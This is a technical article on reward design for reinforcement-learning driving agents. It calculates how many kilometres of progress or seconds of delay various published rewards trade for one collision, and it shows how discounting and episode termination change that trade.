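# How Much Crash Risk Driving Rewards Accept in Exchange for Progress

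## Driving rewards as weighted sums

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Researchers use it, mostly in simulators, to train programs that steer, brake and accelerate a car. For driving, the designer writes a scoring rule that usually adds several terms, including a positive one for progress along the road and a negative one for a collision. The sizes of these two terms determine how many metres of driving make up for one crash, whether or not anyone calculated that distance before training.

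### Reward, return and policy

The number that the program receives at each time step, often a tenth of a second in driving simulators, is the reward. The program's way of choosing actions is its policy, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, define as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training runs in episodes, each of them one drive, and the rewards of an episode add up to its return. Because traffic and chance vary, the same policy earns different returns on different drives. The learning algorithm therefore looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

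J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s at time step t, and E is the average over possible drives. The reward determines which policy counts as best, but a learning algorithm can fall well short of that policy. According to *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, the choice of reward entirely determines what the program learns, because R is the only part of this formula specific to the task. That conclusion is a little too strong.

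The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At a common setting of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Nearly all the papers that Knox and colleagues examined use discounting because it helps training. Knox and colleagues leave it out when they score drives, following the textbook view that a task with a definite end does not need it, so a drive's score is the plain sum of its rewards.

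Once an episode terminates, the program can earn no more reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It lists collisions, reaching the goal, leaving the road and running out of time among the usual triggers for termination. Some set-ups also end the episode if the car stands still too long. When a collision ends the episode, the program loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route, in addition to any penalty the designer has set.

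### Three drives under one reward

The simplest driving reward of this kind has two terms:

r = w_p × (metres travelled) − C × (collision)

The weight w_p is the reward per metre, and C is the collision penalty. The collision term is 1 at the step where the car hits something and 0 at every other step. Suppose that w_p is 0.01 and the trip is 5 kilometres long. The table shows the scores for a completed trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked, with C set to 10 and then to 100.

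| Drive | Calculation | Return if C = 10 | Return if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trip | 5,000 × 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| Crash halfway | 2,500 × 0.01 − C | 15 | −75 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knox and colleagues use these three drives as a test because people can easily rank them, with arriving best, staying parked second, and crashing worst. With a penalty of 10, the reward scores the crash above the parked car. This mistake is easy to make because 10 looks large next to a bonus of 0.01, but the car collects the bonus thousands of times and the penalty once. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, include an example with smaller numbers, in which a car that collects +1 four times and then −1 for crashing finishes with +3, while the idle car gets 0.

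Raising the penalty to 100 corrects the order for this trip, but not for a trip of more than 20 kilometres, where the car has earned over 100 points by the time it crashes at the midpoint. For any finite penalty, the problem returns on a long enough route. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large collision penalty to make collision avoidance dominate every other objective, but in a weighted sum such a penalty dominates progress only up to a certain distance.

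That distance, C divided by w_p, is the exchange rate in its most basic form. It is 1 kilometre with the smaller penalty and 10 kilometres with the larger one. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying both weights by a thousand multiplies every return by a thousand and doesn't change how policies rank. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), on highway driving, uses a weighted sum divided by the total of the weights, so doubling all the weights doesn't change the reward.

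Even a reward that ranks the three drives correctly can tolerate a great deal of crashing, because training compares averages. Knox gives the completed trip a return of 10, the parked car 0 and the crash −50, which is the right order. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. It beats staying parked, though few passengers would get into that car. (The success probability at which the two options tie, the indifference point, puts a figure on this tolerance.)

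### Terms in different units

Real rewards have more than two terms because people care about more than two outcomes of driving. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. The learning algorithm needs a single number, so the designer has to put all of these outcomes on one scale.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that designers use into four groups.

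- Safety terms charge for collisions, and sometimes for near misses as well, for instance when the time left before a projected impact falls below a threshold.
- Progress terms pay for distance, speed or arrival, or charge for each time step that passes.
- Comfort terms charge for harsh acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and sharp steering. A good number of the reviewed rewards have none.
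- Traffic-rule terms cover such things as keeping to the lane and to the speed limit.

The collision term is the crudest of these in many papers. It is often a single constant that the designer sets by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that such a constant penalizes a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers scale the penalty with speed. One version multiplies a constant by (v² + 0.5), where v is the impact speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 201 times the penalty for contact at a standstill. An exchange rate "per collision" therefore means something different under each design, and under the constant penalty it averages over collisions of very different severity.

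In a weighted sum, the weights convert different units into a common one. The reward published with CARLA, as Knox and colleagues set it out, gives 1 point per metre of progress along the route and 0.05 points per km/h gained in speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car moves from fully on the road to fully on the sidewalk, and has similar terms for the opposite lane and for collision damage. Speeding up by 20 km/h therefore earns as many points as one metre of progress, and moving half the car onto the sidewalk cancels one metre. Because these terms score changes, the car regains the points when it leaves the sidewalk, so a short cut across it carries no net sidewalk penalty over a whole drive, before discounting. These trade-offs follow from the weights, though it is hard to believe that anyone held them as opinions about driving.

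A reward without explicit weights still sets how much progress offsets a collision, through the size of each term. Most of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed are plain sums, and they object that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress. The weights are formally equal, but the terms can differ in size. With a penalty of 10 for a collision and a reward of 0.01 per metre, a collision cancels the reward for one kilometre of progress, with or without an explicit weight. If the same 0.01 were given per kilometre instead, a collision would cancel the reward for a thousand kilometres.

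In practice, designers mostly set these weights by tuning. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained program drove to their satisfaction. Knox and colleagues later surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning in general, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) still attributes its weights to "preliminary empirical tuning", with priority for collision avoidance. A designer who works this way judges the weights by how the car drives after a given amount of training with a given algorithm. The tuned weights imply how many metres of progress a crash is worth, but the designer need never consider that number.

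Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives, and the rewards they examined consistently disregard economic aspects such as fuel efficiency and cost. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers fall back on trial and error partly because they lack a principled way to weigh terms in different units. Knox and colleagues also knew of no driving reward that used money as the common unit. The usual sum therefore does not tie the collision penalty to what collisions cost.

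Using a weighted sum is also an assumption. The penalty for a collision is the same whether the car has driven one kilometre or fifty, and enough distance can offset any crash. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, adding the terms is wrong. In scores that multiply their terms, how much a collision lowers the score depends on the other terms.

### Measuring what is wanted and guiding the learner

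Whether an exchange rate reflects values depends on the purpose of the terms. Some terms measure outcomes that people want or want to avoid. Others are hints that designers add to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. Designers use these hints because the informative rewards in driving come late and rarely, and an untrained program may crash for a long time before it ever reaches a destination. The standard advice, which Knox and colleagues draw from two leading textbooks, is to specify how to measure outcomes and let the program learn how to achieve them.

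A toy example from Knox shows how a sensible-looking reward can fail. A program moves around a grid and should reach a goal square as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per move measures exactly that, since the return is the negative of the travel time. A reward of +1 for each move towards the goal lets the program collect +1, step back without a penalty and collect it again, so it gets the highest return by never reaching the goal.

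Driving rewards often include hints about how to drive, known as shaping. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers in their survey clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the lane centre, keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes. They studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still follows this pattern. It rewards distance along the lane and penalises crashes, much like the two-term reward above, but adds a penalty for drifting from the lane centre to the same sum.

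An exchange rate between two reward terms expresses a judgement about what matters only if people care about what both terms measure. If a reward measures fuel and collisions and weighs both correctly, burning more fuel to avoid a crash is the right decision, and the exchange rate expresses such a judgement. An exchange rate between collisions and distance from the lane centre does not, because no one wants lane-centring for its own sake, and a car has to give it up to swerve around a pedestrian.

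Progress does not fit neatly into either category, because passengers want to arrive and metres are only a stand-in for arriving. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. A reward per metre gives both the same average, 25 points on the 5-kilometre trip above, although they would much rather use the second for their own commutes. One could therefore argue that the reward per metre is only a hint, and that we learn nothing about what the designer thinks a crash is worth by dividing C by w_p.

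There is a way to test that defence. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policies as they were. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for example a measure of closeness to the goal, and adds to each step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Along a drive these additions cancel one another until only a term for the starting state remains. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, shaping then contributes the same constant to the return of every policy from a given start, so it cannot favour one policy over another. For drives that end there is a further condition, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states plainly: the potential of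 every terminal state must be zero.

A per-metre reward fails that condition. If the potential is 0.01 times the metres covered so far, and discounting is ignored, the additions during the drive equal the per-metre reward in the example. But the potential has to drop to zero at the end, so the car loses everything it has collected. The trip that crashes halfway gains 25 points, loses them and receives the penalty, for a total of −10 or −100. The completed trip totals zero, the same as the parked car, so the designer has to specify what arriving is worth. In the ordinary reward, the car keeps its 25 points after the crash, and those points change which policy is best, whatever the designer added them for.

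A low collision penalty can also help with training. If the penalty is too high early on, the program may learn to stay parked because it drives too badly for setting off to be worthwhile. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and propose choosing the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. A designer who does this has two sets of weights, and only the final set might express the designer's values. If a paper prints one set without saying which it is, readers can only assume that the program trained on it to the end.

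Even final weights are indirect evidence of what their designers want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a designed reward is only an observation about the designer's goals, and should be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Someone who tunes a penalty on simulated routes of a few hundred metres may not have considered a 20-kilometre commute. A program trained on the commute with the same reward will still optimise for the same trade-off between crashes and progress.

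## Calculating how many kilometres a reward trades for one collision

Dividing the collision penalty by the reward per metre works for the two-term reward, but many published rewards have no per-metre term. Some penalize every second and give a bonus on arrival, while others penalize time and give no positive reward. Knox and colleagues handle all of these by scoring whole drives. They calculate how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of a parked car, and express the result in kilometres per collision.

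### From a published reward to a break-even distance

The calculation requires the full specification of the training task, because a drive's score depends on more than the reward formula. The inputs are every reward term with its units, the length of a time step, the length of the route, the time limit and the events that end an episode. For example, a penalty of 0.01 per step deducts 0.05 points a second if steps last 0.2 seconds, and twice that if they last 0.1. Papers often leave some of this out. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length in full. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers.

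The next step is to use the specification to calculate the returns of the three drives from the earlier example, which are G(success) for the completed trip, G(crash) for the halfway crash and G(parked) for the parked car. Knox and colleagues assume that the car incurs no avoidable penalties on the successful part of a trip. For terms that add to the return, they use the largest possible value or, if the maximum is unclear, one at least as good as the paper's best result. If they can't work out the route length, they use 1 kilometre. With a constant collision penalty, these generous choices make a reward look a little more tolerant of crashes, because a better trip increases the benefit of driving over staying parked.

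The order of the three returns needs a check before going any further. If the crash scores as high as the parked car or higher, the calculation stops, because a driver that crashed halfway through every single trip would still do at least as well as one that stayed at home. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could score stopped there. For the rest, they solve

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

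for p, the share of trips that must succeed for driving to score the same as parking. This is the indifference point. Rearranged, the equation reads

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox and colleagues take the equation from the continuity axiom of utility theory. It is one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a consistent decision-maker chooses as if maximising the average of some numerical score. Under this axiom, for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, there is some probability p at which the decision-maker is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

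The axiom adds little for a reward, because a learning algorithm that maximises expected return already ranks gambles by their average return, so p can be calculated directly. It matters more for people. If their choices about driving satisfy the axiom, they also have an indifference point, which can be compared with the reward's. Someone who believes no benefit justifies any chance of a fatal crash rejects the axiom, though it would be hard to hold that view consistently and still drive to work.

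The last step turns p into a distance. At the indifference point, a driver completes p/(1 − p) trips for every trip that ends in a crash, and the crashed trip adds half a route:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The result is the break-even distance, and a driver that averages fewer kilometres per crash scores worse than a parked car. Knox and colleagues illustrate it with returns of 10 for success, −5 for parking and −10 for a crash. These give p = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. On a 1-kilometre route, the break-even distance is then (0.33 + 0.5) × 1 = 0.83 kilometres.

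A little algebra shows where the number comes from:

p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the denominator is what a completed trip gains. So the break-even distance depends on the parked car's score as much as on the collision penalty, which matters a good deal in the LeTS-Drive case below.

### When the answer is simply C/r

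The full procedure collapses to one division if parking earns nothing and the reward consists only of r points per kilometre and a collision penalty C. On a route of L kilometres, the completed trip earns rL, the crashed trip earns rL/2 − C, and the equation gives

p/(1 − p) = (C − rL/2) / rL = C/(rL) − 1/2

Adding the half for the crashed trip and multiplying by L gives C/r, which doesn't depend on the route length or where the car crashes. If the car crashed a quarter of the way along, a quarter would replace both halves and also cancel.

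With a collision penalty of 100 and 10 points per kilometre, the running example has a break-even distance of 10 kilometres. The returns on the 5-kilometre trip are 50 for finishing, 0 for staying parked and −75 for crashing halfway, so the break-even probability of finishing is p = 75/125 = 0.6. At that probability, the car finishes 1.5 trips per crash and drives another half trip before crashing, which again gives (1.5 + 0.5) × 5 = 10 kilometres per collision. A car that crashes on four out of ten trips therefore earns the same average return as one that stays parked.

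Dividing C by r also gives a meaningful figure when the full procedure has no solution. With a penalty of 10, a car that crashes halfway outscores a parked one, so no p between 0 and 1 solves the equation. C/r is still 1 kilometre, meaning that any driver that averages more than 1 kilometre between crashes outscores a parked car.

Rewards for speed often amount to rewards for distance, because speed added up over time gives distance. If the reward at each step equals the car's speed in metres per second, and steps last 0.1 seconds, the car collects 10 points for each metre it covers, however fast it goes.

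The shortcut does fail when the reward includes an arrival bonus, because the break-even distance then depends on the trip length L. With a bonus B, that distance is L × (C + B/2) / (rL + B). Adding a 50-point bonus to the running example lowers the break-even distance from 10 kilometres to 6.25 on a 5-kilometre trip and to 8.3 on a 10-kilometre trip. The bonus makes driving more attractive, so a driver can crash more often before parking becomes the better choice.

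*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a reward with all of these parts. It gives 1.5 points per unit of forward movement, subtracts 5 for a collision, and adds a speed reward and 10 points for reaching the target. If the unit is a metre, C/r is 3.3 metres. The speed and target rewards mean this isn't the exact break-even distance, but even without them, a car that crashes halfway along any route longer than about 7 metres has earned more than the penalty takes away.

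### A left turn across two lanes

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to take a simulated car through intersections without traffic lights. In the version that Knox and colleagues evaluate, the car starts from a standstill and has 20 seconds to turn left across two lanes. The reward is +1 for getting through, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. It has no term for distance, so C/r can't be used to calculate how many kilometres it trades for one collision.

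Knox and colleagues assume that the path is six 3.35-metre lane widths long, or about 20 metres, and that a successful turn takes 4 seconds.

| Drive | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Completed turn | 1 − (20 steps × 0.01) | 0.8 |
| Parked car | −(100 steps × 0.01) | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − (10 steps × 0.01) | −10.1 |

The order is right, with the crash well below the parked car. The indifference point is

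p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349

and the break-even distance is (0.8349/0.1651 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 kilometres. A car could crash on one turn in six and still tie with a car that sat at the stop line until time ran out.

The 110 metres is a crash rate for left turns, restated as a distance. The whole task is only 20 metres long, and a real trip includes plenty of road between left turns, where this reward doesn't apply. "One turn in six" is probably a better way to express the rate.

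The assumed time of 4 seconds hardly affects the result. Replacing it with 5.40 seconds, the average Isele and colleagues report for their best network on this turn, moves the break-even distance from 0.111 to 0.116 kilometres. The time limit matters much more. They raised it to 60 seconds in a second set of experiments, in which obstacles blocked the car's view. If the rest stays the same, the parked car then scores −3, p falls to 0.65 and the break-even distance drops to 0.047 kilometres. The break-even number of crashes per kilometre therefore more than doubles, although the collision penalty is still 10.

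### Driving through a crowd

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *LeTS-Drive*, built a planner that drives a simulated car among pedestrians. At each decision it searches ahead through possible futures, with neural networks guiding the search, and picks the action with the best expected total reward. The reward plays the same role as in reinforcement learning. It has no positive terms:

- −0.1 at each time step
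- −0.1 more if the car speeds up or slows down on that step
- 0 for reaching the goal
- −1000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian, where v is the car's speed

The maps measure 40 by 40 metres. Over about 1,000 simulated drives, the planner averaged 29.6 seconds to the goal and braked 18.2 times per drive. Knox and colleagues use both figures for the successful trip. They take the path to be 40 metres long and the steps to be 0.1 seconds, so waiting costs one point a second, and they leave the parked car standing for the 120 seconds that Cai and colleagues allowed for a drive. They set the speed at impact to the average speed, 40/29.6 = 1.35 metres per second, which is walking pace. The returns are then:

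G(success) = −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42

G(parked) = −120

G(crash) = −15.71 − 1000 × (1.35² + 0.5) ≈ −2,342

The 15.71 points in the last line are half the points deducted during a successful trip. These returns give p = 2,222/2,310 = 0.9617, and the break-even distance is (25.1 + 0.5) × 0.04 = 1.02 kilometres. So a car that hit a pedestrian about once every kilometre would score the same as one that never moved. This is the stricter of the two rewards that passed the ordering check.

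Knox and colleagues give G(crash) as −515.71 in both the journal article and the preprint. That is −15.71 − 500, the return for a collision at zero speed. It can't be the value they used, because it leads to p = 0.817 and a break-even distance of 0.20 kilometres. Their p of 0.9617 implies a crash return of about −2,344, which agrees, apart from rounding, with the −2,342 obtained by redoing the sum. Their written-out sum also has the 0.5 outside the bracket, which taken literally would give 0.80 kilometres. Only the formula from Cai and colleagues, with the stated speed, reproduces both published results. The figure of −2,342 doesn't appear in the article, but it suggests that the misprint affected an intermediate line and not the conclusion.

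### How much the assumptions move the result

In LeTS-Drive, completing a trip is better than staying parked only because a parked car keeps losing points. A car loses 31 points on a completed trip and 120 points by standing still for two minutes, so each trip gains about 89 points over parking. A crash loses about 2,222 points compared with parking, so it takes 25 completed trips to make up for one crash. That number depends on a time limit that Cai and colleagues chose for their simulations.

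The next table puts other limits into the same equation. Only the 120-second row comes from Knox and colleagues.

| Time limit for the parked car | G(parked) | p | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | −60 | 0.988 | 3.21 km |
| 120 seconds | −120 | 0.962 | 1.02 km |
| 240 seconds | −240 | 0.910 | 0.42 km |
| 600 seconds | −600 | 0.754 | 0.14 km |

Doubling the time limit cuts the break-even distance by more than half, even with the same collision penalty. If the limit is below about 31 seconds, parking scores higher than even a perfect trip, so no crash rate is low enough to make driving worthwhile. The same happens if the parked car scores zero, on the view that a car that never goes out collects no penalties. If the limit is about 2,342 seconds (39 minutes), the parked car scores the same as the one that crashes.

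It is unclear which time limit the calculation should use. Knox and colleagues treat 120 seconds as the end of an episode in their calculation, though they learned that it did not end one in the ordinary sense. The simulation stopped there, and Cai and colleagues left the unfinished drive out of the data from which their network learned to predict returns. One could equally argue that a parked car faces no time limit, so it would lose points forever and almost any driving would beat it. It isn't obvious that a designer who writes −0.1 per step would have either reading in mind.

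The other assumptions behind the 1.02 kilometres affect it by different amounts. Cai and colleagues penalise speeding up as well as slowing down, but report only the number of decelerations. Doubling that count to include accelerations raises the result to 1.04 kilometres. The path length matters much more, because Knox and colleagues use it to calculate the speed at impact, and the collision penalty rises with the square of that speed. If the average path across the map were 60 metres instead of 40, the break-even distance would be 3.1 kilometres. The step length is also uncertain. The planner made about three decisions a second, and if the 0.1 were applied once per decision instead of ten times a second, the result would be around 3.6 kilometres.

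Knox and colleagues expect the qualitative results to hold under other assumptions. That seems right for these two rewards when they are compared with human drivers, who drive much farther between crashes than any of these distances. But break-even distances that differ only by a factor of three are too close to rank two rewards, because a different time limit could reverse the order.

### The price of a collision for a car that is driving anyway

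Break-even distance compares driving with staying parked, so it applies to deciding whether to drive at all. Most decisions during a drive, such as whether to take a gap in traffic or wait for the next one, depend instead on the marginal rate. This is the extra progress or time saved that makes up for one more expected collision.

For a car that drives on without a destination, the marginal rate of the two-term reward is C/r again, because one more crash loses C points and it takes C/r more kilometres to earn them back. On a fixed route, the marginal rate differs from the break-even distance, because the distance is the same however the car drives and the car can gain only time. The two-term reward gives nothing for time, so a car that takes the 5-kilometre trip slowly collects the same 50 points as one that hurries, and hurrying at any extra crash risk lowers the expected return. A reward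 can therefore have a break-even distance of only 1 kilometre and still give a car on a fixed route no reason to take risks. Discounting changes this, since it makes early points worth more than late ones.

If a reward subtracts c points per second and C points per collision, one collision is equivalent to C/c seconds of delay at the margin. LeTS-Drive subtracts 1 point per second and 2,326 points for a collision at 1.35 metres per second, so one collision is equivalent to about 39 minutes of delay. The left-turn reward subtracts 0.05 points per second and 10 points per collision, so one collision is equivalent to 200 seconds of delay.

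| | Isele and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference point p | 0.8349 | 0.9617 |
| Break-even distance | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |
| Collision penalty | 10 | 2,326 at 1.35 m/s |
| Cost of one second | 0.05 | 1 |
| Delay equal to one collision | 200 seconds | 39 minutes |

These time equivalents are rough because they ignore the fact that a crash ends the drive. The car loses any arrival bonus but also avoids the time penalties for the rest of the route. Dividing the whole difference between G(success) and G(crash) by the penalty per second accounts for both effects. This gives 218 seconds for the left turn, mostly because of the lost +1, and 2,310 seconds for LeTS-Drive, which is still about 39 minutes.

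The marginal rate has the advantage of not depending on the time limit. The four rows of the time-limit table for LeTS-Drive run from 0.14 to 3.21 kilometres, but one collision equals 39 minutes of delay in all of them. That is also the time limit, given above, at which a parked car scores the same as one that crashes, because waiting 39 minutes loses about as many points as hitting someone at walking pace. The marginal rate still depends on the step length. If LeTS-Drive penalized time three times a second instead of ten, one collision would equal more than two hours of delay.

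In LeTS-Drive, the collision penalty depends on speed. Contact at a standstill is penalised as much as about 8 minutes of delay, and a collision at 10 metres per second as much as nearly 28 hours. The reward therefore strongly favours slowing down before an unavoidable impact. In the left-turn reward, a collision is equivalent to 200 seconds of delay at any speed.

A manoeuvre that saves t seconds raises the expected return as long as it increases the probability of a collision by less than t divided by the marginal rate, in seconds per collision. In LeTS-Drive, getting through the crowd 10 seconds sooner is worth an increase of up to about 0.4 percentage points in the probability of hitting a pedestrian at walking pace.

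Isele and colleagues report enough data to apply this calculation to real policies. They compared their networks with a rule that waits until the projected time to a collision exceeds a threshold, which they set at the lowest value that produced no collisions. On the left turn across two lanes, successful turns took 7.59 seconds on average under the rule and 5.40 with the best network. Under the reward, saving 2.19 seconds per turn is worth a collision on about 1 per cent of turns. The network collided on only 0.01 per cent, about a hundredth as often, so the reward's trade-off between time and collisions is a poor guide to how often a trained car will crash when the traffic is easy.

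The results were different in the tests with blocked views, where Isele and colleagues doubled the traffic and set the other cars never to slow down. With obstructions 30 metres long, the rule, now allowed to creep forward for a better view, had no collisions but took 28.6 seconds on average and ran out of time on 15.9 per cent of turns. A network with the same option took 11.7 seconds on average and collided on 7.1 per cent of turns. If the reward is the same as before and crashes happen halfway through a turn, the network's average return is about −0.35 and the rule's is about −0.84. The network would keep scoring higher than the rule until it crashed on nearly 12 per cent of turns.

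Isele and colleagues attribute the networks' collisions to the known difficulty of shaping a reward so that learning reaches zero crashes. That may well be part of the reason, but by these numbers the driver that crashes earns more reward than the other, so a learning algorithm that compared the two would pick it. More training wouldn't necessarily change that, because the ranking comes from the reward's trade-off of 200 seconds per collision.

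## Adjusting for discounting, episode endings and time steps

Most of the rates calculated so far come from adding up a reward as printed. During training, though, the algorithm usually maximises a discounted sum, and in many simulators a crash also ends the episode. In one published reward, these two settings together make the effective penalty for a collision a hundred times the printed one.

### Whether discounting belongs to the task

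Knox and colleagues score drives without discounting because they regard the discount factor as part of the solution, not the task. A reward should measure what people want from a drive, and hardly anyone thinks a crash in the tenth minute matters less than one in the first. Omitting discounting also fits their rule, applied elsewhere, that nobody should adjust a problem to suit one candidate solution.

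The case against using the plain sum is that training optimises the discounted sum, and the two can have different best policies. Some training tasks also have no usable plain sum. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, trained a simulated car with no time limit and no destination, so it drove until it failed. A car that never failed would collect points forever, and the plain sum couldn't rank two such cars. To score this reward, Knox and colleagues had to assume a 1-kilometre route with an end. Their own checklist also lists the discount factor as part of a full problem specification.

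The plain sum is better for judging whether a reward reflects acceptable values, and the discounted sum is better for predicting what driving behavior training will encourage. The two sums are equal in LeTS-Drive because its discount factor is 1.

### The reward lost when a crash ends the episode

Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s. They improve the estimate by moving it towards a target. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, a paper on small cars that learn to race, write the standard target as

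y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the step causes a collision and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the value of the next state, V, which is the discounted reward the vehicle would still have earned from there. On a safe step, the target is r + γV. On a step with a collision, the penalty applies and the factor (1 − c) removes the future, which leaves r − C. The difference is the effective price of a collision that ends the episode:

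effective price = C + γV

A car that earns a steady r points per step, with no end in sight, has V = r/(1 − γ). Dividing the effective price by r then gives the price in steps of driving:

C/r + γ/(1 − γ)

The second term depends only on the discount factor γ. It is 99 steps at γ = 0.99 and 9 steps at γ = 0.9.

Ending the episode at a collision raises the effective penalty, but discounting limits the increase. In the running example, with a penalty of 100 and 0.01 points per metre, a car at 10 metres per second earns 0.01 points per 0.1-second step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted future reward V is 1 point, so the effective penalty is only about 101. Without discounting, a crash halfway through the 5-kilometre trip forfeits the remaining 25 points, and the effective penalty is 125.

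When a reward only deducts points for time, as in LeTS-Drive, V is negative, so ending the episode at a crash lowers the effective crash penalty. If such a reward deducted 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, V on a very long drive would be −100, and crashing at once would score better than driving on unless the crash penalty exceeded 99.

### Two published rewards with discounting

Toromanoff and colleagues' reward gives up to 1 point per step when the car matches a desired speed, and −1 when the episode ends in a collision or another failure. *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) trained a car in CARLA by having it copy human driving and then improve through reinforcement learning. Its reward subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and adds the car's speed in km/h at each step, up to 25 when following a lane and 35 when going straight through an intersection. Both use steps of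 0.1 seconds.

Neither paper reports the effective crash penalties below. They come from putting the published settings into the formula, assuming that the car earns the maximum reward at every step and would not have crashed later.

| | Toromanoff and colleagues | Liang and colleagues (following a lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty C | 1 | 100 |
| Highest reward per step r | 1 | 25 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.9 |
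| Future reward V | 100 | 250 |
| Effective price C + γV | 100 | 325 |
| Effective price in driving time | 10 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Penalty alone in driving time | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Without discounting, the crash penalty of 1 offsets the reward from only 0.8 metres of driving at 30 km/h. Including the reward forfeited when the crash ends the episode raises the loss to the equivalent of 10 seconds of driving, or about 83 metres. Nearly all of this loss is forfeited reward, so setting the penalty to 0 would reduce it by only 1 per cent.

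The penalty in CIRL is worth four times as much driving as the one that Toromanoff and colleagues used, but its effective penalty is only about an eighth as large because its discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about one second. A collision one second ahead counts 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a collision three seconds ahead counts 4 per cent as much. Knox and colleagues assumed that the car in CIRL drives at 60 km/h and earns 60 points per step, which is above the published cap. With their figure, the effective penalty falls to 1.1 seconds of driving.

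Suppose that a car stops for a pedestrian, gives up all its reward for two seconds, and then carries on as before. Stopping loses V(1 − γ²⁰), which is 220 points in CIRL. A collision has an effective penalty of 325 points, so stopping gives more expected reward only if the chance of a collision is above 68 per cent. This figure is rough because the car could slow down a little instead of stopping. If a collision incurred only the published 100-point penalty and driving then continued, even a certain collision would not justify the stop, because two seconds of driving earn 500 points before discounting.

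With γ = 0.99 and the reward that Toromanoff and colleagues used, the same stop would be worthwhile at a collision risk of 18 per cent, but only if stopping reduced the reward. In their main version, the desired speed falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light, so a car that brakes properly still earns the full reward.

Toromanoff and colleagues also trained a version in which the desired speed stayed at 40 km/h everywhere, so that the car could learn to brake only from the end of the episode. This car ran about 70 per cent of red lights and hit about 60 per cent of pedestrians. Cars trained with the adjusted speed passed about 98 per cent of lights without a violation and avoided 82 to 85 per cent of pedestrians in the two best configurations. By the formula, ending the episode should have been enough to make braking worthwhile. A car that runs a red light earns no further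 reward, whereas waiting 30 seconds for green and then driving on is worth about 5 points. Stopping for two seconds to avoid hitting a pedestrian preserves about 82 of the 100 points.

The effective penalty therefore applies to the best policy, which training may not get near. This may be partly because V depends on how well the car already drives. A car that crashes about every three seconds but otherwise earns full reward has a V of about 22 instead of 100, so it loses only 23 points in a collision. The effective penalty rises as the driving improves, much like the rising penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed, except that no designer chooses its final value.

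### Why the forfeited reward does not make parking better

The effective penalty applies when a car is already driving and chooses between a riskier and a safer manoeuvre. It raises the marginal rate because another collision loses the car its future reward as well as incurring the collision penalty. It doesn't affect the choice between driving and staying parked, because a parked car never earns that future reward either.

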